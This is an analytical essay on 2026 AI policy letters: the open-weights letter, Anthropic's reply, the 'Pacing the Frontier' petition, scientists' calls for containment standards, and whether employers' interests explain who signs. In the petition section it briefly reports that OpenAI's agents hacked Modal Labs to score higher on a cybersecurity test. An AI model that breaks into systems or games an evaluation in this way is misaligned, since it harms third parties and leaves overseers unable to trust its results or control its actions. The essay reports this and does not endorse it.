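The signers also argued that openness makes AI safer. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. Outside researchers can examine an open model, while a closed one may fail in ways that only its developer can see. If the whole economy relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signers cited the precedent of open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which many programmers have tested and repaired.

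Open-weight models are only partly like open-source software. A programmer can read source code, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights in the same way. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that developers can also publish the weights without the full training code or dataset. Researchers can still learn a great deal by running and altering the model. Fixing flaws is a bigger problem. Users of an open-source program install a fix because the flaw endangers them, but if an open-weight model is found to help make biological weapons, people who want such a weapon will keep the old copy.

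The signers conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they thought a ban was the wrong response. They asked officials to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They also wanted the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the signers had used the closed-model companies' own safety argument against them.

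### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei responded on behalf of Anthropic three days later. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most probably China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Public weights have little to do with this. He pointed out that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

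Open weights matter more to his second fear, that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that a model will not reliably do what its developers intend. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or withdraw it. But Amodei saw no use in barring legitimate American businesses from such models, since they are unlikely to be the attackers.

He proposed three measures instead:

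- The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stop smuggling.
- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should pass mandatory safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, takes much less computing power than training it from scratch. Amodei argued that distillation therefore lets Chinese companies get around limits on chips and come within a few months of the best American models, though not overtake them.

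The two sides are closer on distillation than their tone suggests. Microsoft and its co-signers defended it as a common technique but accepted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. Amodei wrote that he wanted the same thing. They would probably disagree about what is unlawful. A company that breaks a supplier's terms of use by copying its model's answers may not have broken the law, and neither text specifies which cases should count as unlawful.

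The letters disagree outright about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even in the best case. Defenders could do better in computer security, where they can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it. The letter's signers make a general claim about security that doesn't distinguish between the two fields, so they may be right about hacking but wrong about viruses.

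Amodei also wanted to settle the matter with tests, which is sensible because the question is empirical. Testers can show that a model is dangerous today, but they can't try every way people might later modify it.

Critics questioned his motives. Two days before Microsoft's letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models, and that closed-model companies stood to gain from the extra scrutiny. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who said this could amount to regulatory capture. Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

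The exemption for weaker models partly addresses this, but a uniform test would still be harder for open models to pass because testers would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. Anthropic's own alternative is gated access. According to The Next Web, Project Glasswing lets vetted organisations use Anthropic's cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws while the company keeps the weights. That gives some defenders a head start on attackers, which a public release can't do, but Anthropic decides which defenders get it.

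### What the pacing petition asks for

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared the day after Amodei's reply and a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In that breach, OpenAI's AI agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios. Nearly every clause of the petition, which Mowshowitz reprints in full, limits what a signer has to believe.

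An optimist can sign the petition's opening as easily as a pessimist because it expresses the hope that AI could create "a dramatically better future" but adds that this is not guaranteed.

The letter then says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that there is "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control them. A signer need not share the companies' belief, because the letter only reports it. There was some public evidence for that belief by then. Willison mentions that Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own AI tool and that OpenAI had used AI to cut the cost of running its models by 20%.

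The drafters then write that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. This wording is the main reason the petition isn't a call to slow down. The signers didn't agree on whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when it would be. His colleague Jason Wolfe thought the world might never use the tools. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought it might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. All of them could support preparations, because it takes time to negotiate an agreement and work out how to check compliance, and they feared there would be too little time once the need was obvious.

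According to the petition, the companies have not solved this themselves because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down than that all of them race, but each gains by racing whatever the others do. They can escape only if each can check that the others are keeping an agreement, and the signers say the world lacks the tools for that.

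The drafters present their request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares thought they were pretending that someone had the problem under control. Mowshowitz thought they were trying to win over the White House by linking the request to existing policy. Mowshowitz's reading seems likelier. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models, forcing Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

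But controlling releases is a poor way to limit the danger the petition describes, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research without selling it. Wolfe therefore wanted companies to disclose how they use their models internally as well as what they release.

The petition asks the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development, but doesn't specify the tools. The policy analyst Tim Fist, whom Mowshowitz cites, suggested starting with transparency, more expertise inside government and better enforcement of chip export controls. Mowshowitz also links to research on whether someone with enough information can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. If so, an inspector could in principle rerun a sample of a company's work to check whether the company had reported it truthfully.

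### Objections to pacing

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would hold back just because American companies did, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. This would be a serious objection to a slowdown by the United States alone, particularly if the American lead is only a few months. It is weaker against the petition, which asks for an international effort. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start.

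Robert O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the petition, defended it in his blog post *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He argued that keeping control of AI is in China's interest too, though each side would need ways to verify what the other was doing. He added that the leading Chinese companies publish their weights, and that outsiders would notice if they stopped. But Amodei, who also signed, had just warned about a Chinese model trained in secret, which published weights would not reveal. Inspectors would have to look for chips and data centres instead. Nobody yet knows whether that would work well enough, and finding out is one of the petition's requests.

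Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the signers of bad faith. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote. A company can stop for a while. Sam Altman said that the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But a long halt by one company would mostly let its rivals pull ahead, and companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out when he signed. That legal problem is a good reason to involve the government. Sinofsky still has a point about the executives, because the petition doesn't include a public promise from them to slow down if their competitors did the same, which would have required little sacrifice.

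Other critics say that established companies want rules that keep out newcomers. O'Callahan replied that every signatory he knew was sincere. That may well be true, but a sincere person can support a rule that also protects their employer. The effect on competition will depend on which rules are adopted. Limits on the largest training projects would mainly restrict the biggest companies, while requiring every developer to have a licence would be hardest on small ones.

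Those who want to speed up object for a different reason, which is that they think America must win the AI race. O'Callahan asked them where the finish line is and what experience they have controlling something much more intelligent than themselves. His questions are fair, but they don't address the fear of a powerful rival, which Amodei shares.

Soares thought the petition was much too mild. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by saying it could improve people's commutes. He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because AI also has the potential to kill everyone. He doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain machines improving themselves, and thought mentioning such measures made the problem look easier than it is.

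Mowshowitz agreed with some of this and wished the first sentence were stronger, but he replied that security and oversight help even if they aren't sufficient. The bridge comparison is persuasive about candour but less so about what to do. No authority can yet stop frontier AI development the way one can close a bridge, and if one developer stopped, a rival could build something more dangerous. The petition is an attempt to create such an authority. Soares could answer that governments won't create one unless experts tell them plainly how bad things might get. Fist noted that the petition also lacks evidence about the risks or the pace of AI that would convince a lawmaker.

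### The scientists' letters of autumn 2026

On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" in an *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the Society's president. They asked the Society to declare an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026), and to use its authority to persuade the government and the media, according to Kovalenko's Ukrainian article *Математики говорять про надзвичайну загрозу від ШІ* (2026). Other mathematicians could sign a public version, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), and the total rose to almost 200 within a day.

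AI had recently solved difficult mathematical problems, so the signers had their own evidence of how fast it was improving. Green (2026) wrote in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that people often dismiss warnings as hype from AI companies, but that mathematicians could see the progress independently. The signers declared that none of them had any significant involvement with such companies. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry. The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at a very hard intellectual task, but much weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of it.

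They asked for recognition of a problem and left the remedy to others. The Society apparently responded with a conference. In *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Luckhurst (2026) thought it unclear whether they had wanted a conference.

Other scientists were more specific. By 19 September, more than 100 AI experts had called for independent oversight of the most advanced AI companies (Vennavally-Rao, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, 2026). On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. It would set standards for containment, meaning ways to stop a model from getting out of its test environment, and would keep a registry of serious incidents (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*,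 2026).

The October signers wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent supervision. They also wanted developers to adopt strict standards immediately, while governments worked on the new body. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* adds that the registry would cover all failures of control and containment. The signers thought the public should eventually see the registry. Nichols (2026) centred his report, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, on this request for openness about breaches.

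This proposal is much narrower than a prohibition on superintelligence. It responds to incidents that have already happened, and people can sign it without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Its main opponents are people who think existing rules are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act could already deal with rogue AI. The October signers said that voluntary promises were not enough. A month earlier, six large technology companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which has no formal means of enforcement.

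Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. Engineers often respond to failures by setting standards and recording accidents, so someone who agrees with him could still support a registry while doubting that it needs an international body.

### Which requests really conflict

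| Requests | Do they conflict? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on superintelligence; tools for pacing | No | Governments would need similar tools to enforce a prohibition |
| Prohibition on superintelligence; open weights | At the frontier | Others could use a very capable published model to work towards superintelligence |
| Open weights; Anthropic's mandatory tests | Yes | Officials could block a model before it had harmed anyone |
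| Open weights; tools for pacing | Only if someone uses the tools | Nobody can slow down work on models that people have already downloaded |
| Open weights; October containment standards | For models that can carry out cyberattacks | A developer can't isolate a model after publishing it |
| Mathematicians' emergency; any of the others | No | The mathematicians asked for recognition of a danger, not for a particular rule |

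People whose goals conflict can still make compatible requests. The OpenAI employee who goes by viemccoy signed the pacing petition while hoping for "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". He could hardly sign the superintelligence statement. He sees pacing as a way to reach superintelligence safely, but many of the statement's supporters don't want anyone to build it at all.

One person could consistently sign both July letters. Microsoft's signers opposed "premature" restrictions, which leaves room for later ones. The pacing signers asked for tools but did not ask anyone to use them. A researcher might think that today's open-weight models do more good than harm and also want governments to be ready for much stronger ones. That researcher could support limits on computing power for new training, which would not restrict existing open models.

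That position becomes harder to hold as open models improve. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can do most AI research by itself. Anyone with enough chips could then use it to build a better one, and governments would have to watch every large data centre instead of a few companies, which would make the option to buy time much less useful. Someone who has signed both letters therefore needs to decide how capable a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private, and neither letter gives an answer.

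The letters' goals also favour different numbers of companies at the frontier. Microsoft and its co-signers want to keep the frontier "plural", with many organisations building advanced models. More competitors might prevent one company from gaining too much power, but they would also make an agreement on pacing harder to negotiate and check.

### Forecasts, trust and recall

The superintelligence statement and the pacing petition depend heavily on forecasts. If AI will soon do most AI research, preparing now is urgent, and even a prohibition may be reasonable. If progress will stall well before superintelligence, a prohibition on it would be mostly symbolic and pacing tools would go unused. Building tools that aren't needed would waste some money and diplomatic effort, but building them too late would be a more serious mistake, because they could no longer provide extra time. This makes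 the petition easier to defend under uncertainty than a prohibition, whose downsides could be large if it blocked something safe.

The arguments about China, voluntary promises and regulatory capture are mostly about trust, so better forecasts wouldn't settle them. O'Callahan and Catalini could agree on exactly when AI will automate research and still disagree about whether China would keep an agreement. The October signers don't trust companies to police themselves, while Microsoft and its co-signers don't want a few providers to control critical technology. Some opponents of pacing fear international tyranny and trust governments least of all. Good verification would reduce the need for trust between rivals, but citizens would still have to trust the inspectors.

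In the open-weights dispute, both sides agree that nobody can recall a published model, but they disagree about how much this matters. A company that waits can still publish later, which favours caution when a model might have a new and dangerous ability. But waiting also keeps the model from defenders and researchers, and it achieves little if an equally capable model is already public. Kimi K3, for example, was already public and had most of the abilities of a slightly weaker American model. The case for holding back is therefore strongest for the first model to cross a dangerous threshold, and it weakens with each comparable model that others release.

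## How far do employers and money explain who signs?

Critics of almost every letter on AI have accused its signers of protecting their own income. If they are right, companies should sign letters that favour rules costing their rivals more than themselves, and employees should sign letters that suit their employer. Evidence that many companies or employees signed against their own interests would cast doubt on this incentive hypothesis.

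The two letters of July 2026 are a good test of how far employers and money explain who signs, because they appeared four days apart and readers can see where the signers' money comes from. Only organisations signed the open-weights letter, while individual employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". Managers are supposed to look after their shareholders, so it is unsurprising when a company signs what suits it. An employee who signs as an individual is offering a personal judgement, so any influence from the employer matters more.

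### Who gains from open models?

Companies that make money from open-weight models in different ways supported Microsoft's letter.

| Company | Main AI business | Likely effect of good free models | Position on the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | More customers who need chips | Signed |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software | More demand for its data centres, less dependence on one supplier | Organised it |
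| Meta | AI inside its own apps; has published open models | Cheaper technology, weaker rivals | Signed |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Cheaper competition | Absent at first, signed later |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Cheaper competition | Did not sign, published a reply |

Chips and models are complements, which means that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. If anyone can download a good model for free, more businesses will want to buy chips to run it, or rent them from a cloud company. Nvidia and Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to sign, even if they also fully believed the letter's arguments about security and competition.

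But Microsoft and Nvidia also had money in closed models. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Competition from free models would make those stakes less valuable. Chips and cloud computing probably matter more to both companies, so the hypothesis could still hold. However, a large technology company has so many interests that a critic can find one to explain almost any signature.

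OpenAI was absent from the letter on the first day, as the hypothesis predicts, but signed later. It had published open-weight models in August 2025, so it was not purely a closed-model company. The letter also left room for later restrictions, and staying off a list with so many of its partners and customers may have looked bad. Whatever the reason, OpenAI gave up little by signing, and readers can infer little from the signature about what its managers think.

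Anthropic's absence fits its commercial interest too, but it also fits what Dario Amodei says he believes about biological weapons, so the absence can't show which mattered more. The prediction about companies is accurate overall, but it rarely rules out the companies' own explanations.

### "Pacing the Frontier" by employer

The copy of the petition's list that akrolsmir made on 28 July gives each signer's employer, even for anonymous signers. The same day, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, looked up the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn. Combining the two gives a rough estimate of the share of each company's staff who signed.

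| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers | LinkedIn headcount | Signers as share of headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47.0% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29.1% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 16.8% | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5.5% | – | – |
| All others | 18 | 1.6% | – | – |

Trask himself used slightly later counts of signers and got 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9%. He counted by searching the web page for each company's name, which could also pick up names mentioned in comments.

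The LinkedIn headcounts are a bigger source of error, because some people forget to update their profiles when they leave and others have no profile. Anthropic's figure is at least plausible, since *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put its staff at more than 5,000 in November. These errors are also unlikely to account for the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The two shares would be equal only if OpenAI employed about 3,450 people, a third of the LinkedIn figure.

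The Google percentage is much less reliable. Google's signers include people at Google Cloud and elsewhere in the company, but the headcount of 10,219 can only be for Google DeepMind or a similar part of it. Google as a whole employs well over 150,000 people, and dividing by that number would give about 0.1%. Meta's percentage has the same problem, because most of its tens of thousands of employees do not work on AI models.

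At first sight the ranking supports the incentive hypothesis, because the petition did best where managers approved of it. Anthropic endorsed the petition as a company, and Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it. OpenAI also endorsed it, and its chief scientist and chief research officer signed. Mowshowitz found that the one company conspicuously missing was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX owned by then.

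But Anthropic also attracts people who were already worried about AI. According to Nolan, most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected risks. People with those beliefs would be more likely both to work at Anthropic and to sign the petition, so its employees would make up a large share of the signers even if none of them felt pressure to sign.

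Jacob Coxon signed in July as an Anthropic researcher, when his signature suited his employer. He resigned in September over safety, and on 19 November he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. They were demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Coxon's worry about AI clearly did not depend on keeping his job, which suggests that at least some people whose signatures suit their employers sincerely believe what they sign.

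How the organisers recruited signers also affected the numbers. Mowshowitz thought they had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. Colleagues then pass the link to people they know, so a company where the organisers had more friends would have more signers, whatever its commercial interests.

It is unclear whether a slowdown would serve an AI company's interests. It could protect a leading company from rivals that are catching up, or reduce the revenue that company needs to pay for data centres. A smaller company might welcome a chance to catch up. John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller company Thinking Machines, heads the list of signatories. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He was asking his own company to do more work without waiting for a law, though a critic could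 still call that self-serving.

Job titles are more informative than employers. Many signers work on safety, and pacing would probably make their teams more important. Others train the models, and a slowdown would interrupt their projects. These signers include the head of pretraining systems at OpenAI and several colleagues who work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Recruiters, a public-sector salesperson and a content producer also signed. They may have no special knowledge of the risk, but their pay depends on the business growing.

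However, none of them gave up anything by signing, because an employee can support preparations for a slowdown without losing a day's work or any stock. Signing a call for an immediate halt would have been much stronger evidence of sincerity.

### Signing against an employer

Meta is a better test of the prediction about employees. It signed the open-weights letter as a company, and it was not one of the two companies that Mowshowitz reported had endorsed the pacing petition. Yet four days after the open-weights letter came out, the petition's signatories included Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, a vice-president for AI research, and the director of alignment and risk. Zhao wrote on the petition's website that progress in AI would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks", though according to the site, all comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company.

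A person can consistently support both letters, so Zhao's signature isn't open rebellion. He also wrote that the leading companies were "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people", which might please Meta's investors. Still, a chief scientist who wanted only to please his employer could have chosen not to sign. Microsoft employs more than 200,000 people, but hardly any of them signed, and those who did are counted among the 18 signers from smaller groups.

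The 2024 dispute over SB 1047 is a clearer case. This Californian bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, and OpenAI and Meta opposed it. That September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including those two, publicly asked the governor to sign it. The former employees had less to lose, but the current ones at OpenAI and Meta were contradicting their employer on a bill awaiting the governor's decision. The incentive hypothesis can't explain their support for the bill, although they were a tiny fraction of the workforce.

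Employees can also act on interests that differ from their managers'. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff defied the board by threatening to leave unless it brought back Sam Altman. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many of the staff surely admired Altman, but they also had a good financial reason to want him back.

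### Anonymous signers and people who stay silent

On 28 July, 23.5% of the pacing petition's signers were anonymous, compared with 46% (six of 13) for the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. The 2024 letter criticised its signers' employers, while the largest employers on the pacing list supported the petition. The lower share of anonymous signers on the petition is consistent with people hiding their names for fear of their managers, though 13 people is a very small group.

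More surprisingly, nearly a quarter of the pacing signers hid their names even though their chief executives were endorsing the text. Some may have signed before they knew about the endorsements. Others may have worried about a future employer, online abuse, or the US government, which decides whether foreign staff can stay in the country. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who signed by name, mentioned in his comment that he was a foreign national, but gave this as a reason to want American leadership on the issue.

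Signers don't always choose to be anonymous. The OpenAI employee known online as roon said he signed with his real name, but the organisers "decided it's cooler" to print his pseudonym.

Fear of signing is hard to measure because people who were afraid to sign don't appear on the list. More than 90% of Anthropic's staff did not sign, even though their chief executive did. They may have disagreed, been too busy, disliked petitions or never seen the link. Support from executives can also create pressure to sign, since a junior employee may find it awkward to be the only person on a team who hasn't. But so many staff didn't sign that the pressure can't have been overwhelming.

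### The regulatory capture charge

The incentive hypothesis does the most political damage as an accusation of regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape rules to serve themselves. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears about AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

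A safety law can benefit large companies by burdening their smaller competitors more. Suppose that complying with the law costs $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that brings in $10 million. The large company could therefore support the law, pay its own share and still gain from having fewer competitors.

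The history of AI letters offers some support for the suspicion that money influences who signs. Musk signed the pause letter of March 2023 about two weeks after registering xAI, his own AI company. A six-month pause would have given a newcomer time to hire people and buy chips without OpenAI getting further ahead. Emad Mostaque also signed while running Stability AI, which was well behind OpenAI in language models.

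The presence of signers with a financial interest does not show that the other signers had the same motive. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists, who wanted sobriety, and bootleggers, who wanted customers, both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays in the American South. One has to look at what such a law does to find out whether the supporters who hoped to profit got what they wanted.

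Anthropic's defenders dispute that it behaves like a bootlegger. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, answered Sacks by calling Anthropic "one of the good guys" for trying to deploy AI thoughtfully. His reply judges the company's character but doesn't address the charge. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) stressed how much he agreed with the Trump administration, including with Vice President JD Vance on maximising applications that help people.

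The rules themselves are a better defence. SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed in September 2025 with Anthropic's support, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's July 2026 proposal for mandatory tests would exempt weaker models. These exemptions answer the charge that Anthropic is trying to crush startups, but not the charge that it wants rules that suit it better than other large companies. Anthropic already runs extensive safety tests, for example, so a law requiring them would change less there than at a rival that tests less.

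Taking a strong position on safety can also hurt a company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that its position could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Lawyers put every conceivable danger into such documents to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But Sacks's attack shows that the backlash was real, and a company that wanted only favours from Washington would have found it easier to say what the administration wanted to hear.

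Some people signed against much clearer interests. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Two years later he signed the pause letter, even though it applied to Anthropic too and he stood to lose money. He had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which wrote the letter, so he may have cared about the institute's reputation. Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers freely, and signed the statement on extinction risk later that month.

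People who accuse Anthropic of arguing from financial interest have financial interests too. A venture capitalist may own shares in startups that a safety law would burden, and chipmakers sell more if AI development doesn't slow down. Dismissing Anthropic's arguments because of a financial motive would therefore mean dismissing many of the arguments against regulation as well.

### *The MisAnthropic Statement*

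In November 2026, people who had disagreed with one another for years made several of these charges together in the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI that could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". They say it has used its safety image to court investors, employees and the public, weakened its safety pledges, and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its attempt to gain power.

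The organisers timed the statement for effect, publishing it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The offering raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, and a reputation for safety was part of what investors were buying. The Center for AI Safety was vague about its own part. It wrote in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, its newsletter reported that it had led the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website are the Center's.

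The statement had 92 signers at its launch. Around 20 lead or work for groups that campaign on AI, and about a dozen are mathematicians, three of them Fields medallists. Others include the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, two Nobel laureates, and eight philosophers. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, pointed out that the signers include both Max Tegmark of FLI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said the signers "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that believes its own dominance is good for the world.

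That agreement depends partly on the wording. A supporter of open models can take "self-serving regulation" to mean rules that are too strict for startups, which is Sacks's complaint. The Center for AI Safety means nearly the opposite, because it accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Both could be partly right. A large company might want one national standard that is strict enough to bind careless rivals but replaces tougher state laws. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October 2026 partly fit this description. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He also thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

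Several signers stood to gain from Anthropic's embarrassment. At least eight of the 92 run or fund AI businesses, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs River AI. The head of the Authors Guild and the novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig also signed. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites. But these people are a minority, and signers such as number theorists and moral philosophers have no obvious financial reason to criticise Anthropic.

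None of the 92 signers listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta as a current employer, although more than 98% of the pacing petition's signers worked at those four companies. This fits the prediction about employees very well. An Anthropic employee who agreed with the statement would have had to publicly attack the company under their full name just as its shares went on sale. The pacing petition allowed anonymous signatures, and its organisers didn't ask anyone to call their employer reckless.

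Some critics on the list are also milder than its language suggests. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), set out his view the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He didn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you think you can do it more safely than others. He was confident only that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary. Amodei could answer that he signed the pacing petition for this reason. Soares would probably reply that signing one cautious text is far from doing everything possible.

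Ten days after the statement, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's record in general terms, telling Nolan that it had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful and show that caution can be good for business. This answers the accusation of hypocrisy, because a company that believes in leading by example has to stay near the front. It doesn't answer the more specific charge that Anthropic dropped its commitments in February to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. That charge matters because a race to the top needs at least one company to keep a promise even when that puts it at a disadvantage.

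The pacing petition seems unlikely to be a publicity campaign by Anthropic, even though the company has been accused of using safety as a brand and its employees make up nearly half of the signatories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, one of the petition's two organisers. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed".

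### Who pays the organisers?

The nonprofits behind the letters need money too, and some of it comes from people with a stake in AI. Musk gave $10 million to FLI's research programme in 2015, which is one reason critics called the pause letter his. But in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. With a gift that large, FLI can take positions that almost any company or donor dislikes and still stay open.

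Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the Center for AI Safety about $10 million in 2022 and 2023. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The Center still led a campaign against Anthropic, which suggests that donors' investments don't control what it publishes. An Anthropic supporter could point instead to Hendrycks's tie to xAI, a competitor he began advising when it launched in 2023. He took only a token salary, so money is a poor explanation for what he has done since.

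In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI pursued this kind of suspicion by sending subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, to find out whether Musk was behind them. Encode denied that he was. A year later, Encode helped to organise the pacing petition, which OpenAI endorsed. Answering a subpoena takes time and legal fees that small groups can't easily spare, so the episode also gave other nonprofits a reason to hesitate before criticising a rich company.

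The prospect of gifts can have the same effect without any threat. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees have also promised shares to charity. Now that investors can trade those shares, AI safety groups are obvious recipients of the money. A group that agreed with every word of *The MisAnthropic Statement* might still have decided not to sign, to avoid offending these donors. This is almost impossible to check from outside, because giving that reason in public could offend them too. The safety groups that did sign are therefore likely to be the ones that have secure funding or no hope of getting money from Anthropic.

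An organiser's income can influence what an open letter asks for, even when no AI company is involved. BCS called for professional standards in AI in 2023. It also awards professional qualifications in computing, so its members and its finances would benefit if employers began to demand those qualifications. Professional standards may still be a good idea.

Academics can also have ties to companies that their titles don't show. Dawn Song signed the 2023 extinction statement as a Berkeley professor and the pacing petition as a Meta vice-president. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, is listed on that petition only under OpenAI. Universities also depend on companies for grants, computing power and their students' jobs. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society addressed this by declaring their independence. Other organisers could easily go further by asking each signer to disclose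 their employers, shares and grants from the past few years.

### What a motive changes

An argument isn't wrong just because someone has a motive for making it. If Amodei says that someone could use a published model to make a biological weapon, the claim is true or false whether or not Anthropic would profit from a rule against publishing such models, and testers can examine the model to check. The same goes for Nvidia's view that open models help defenders.

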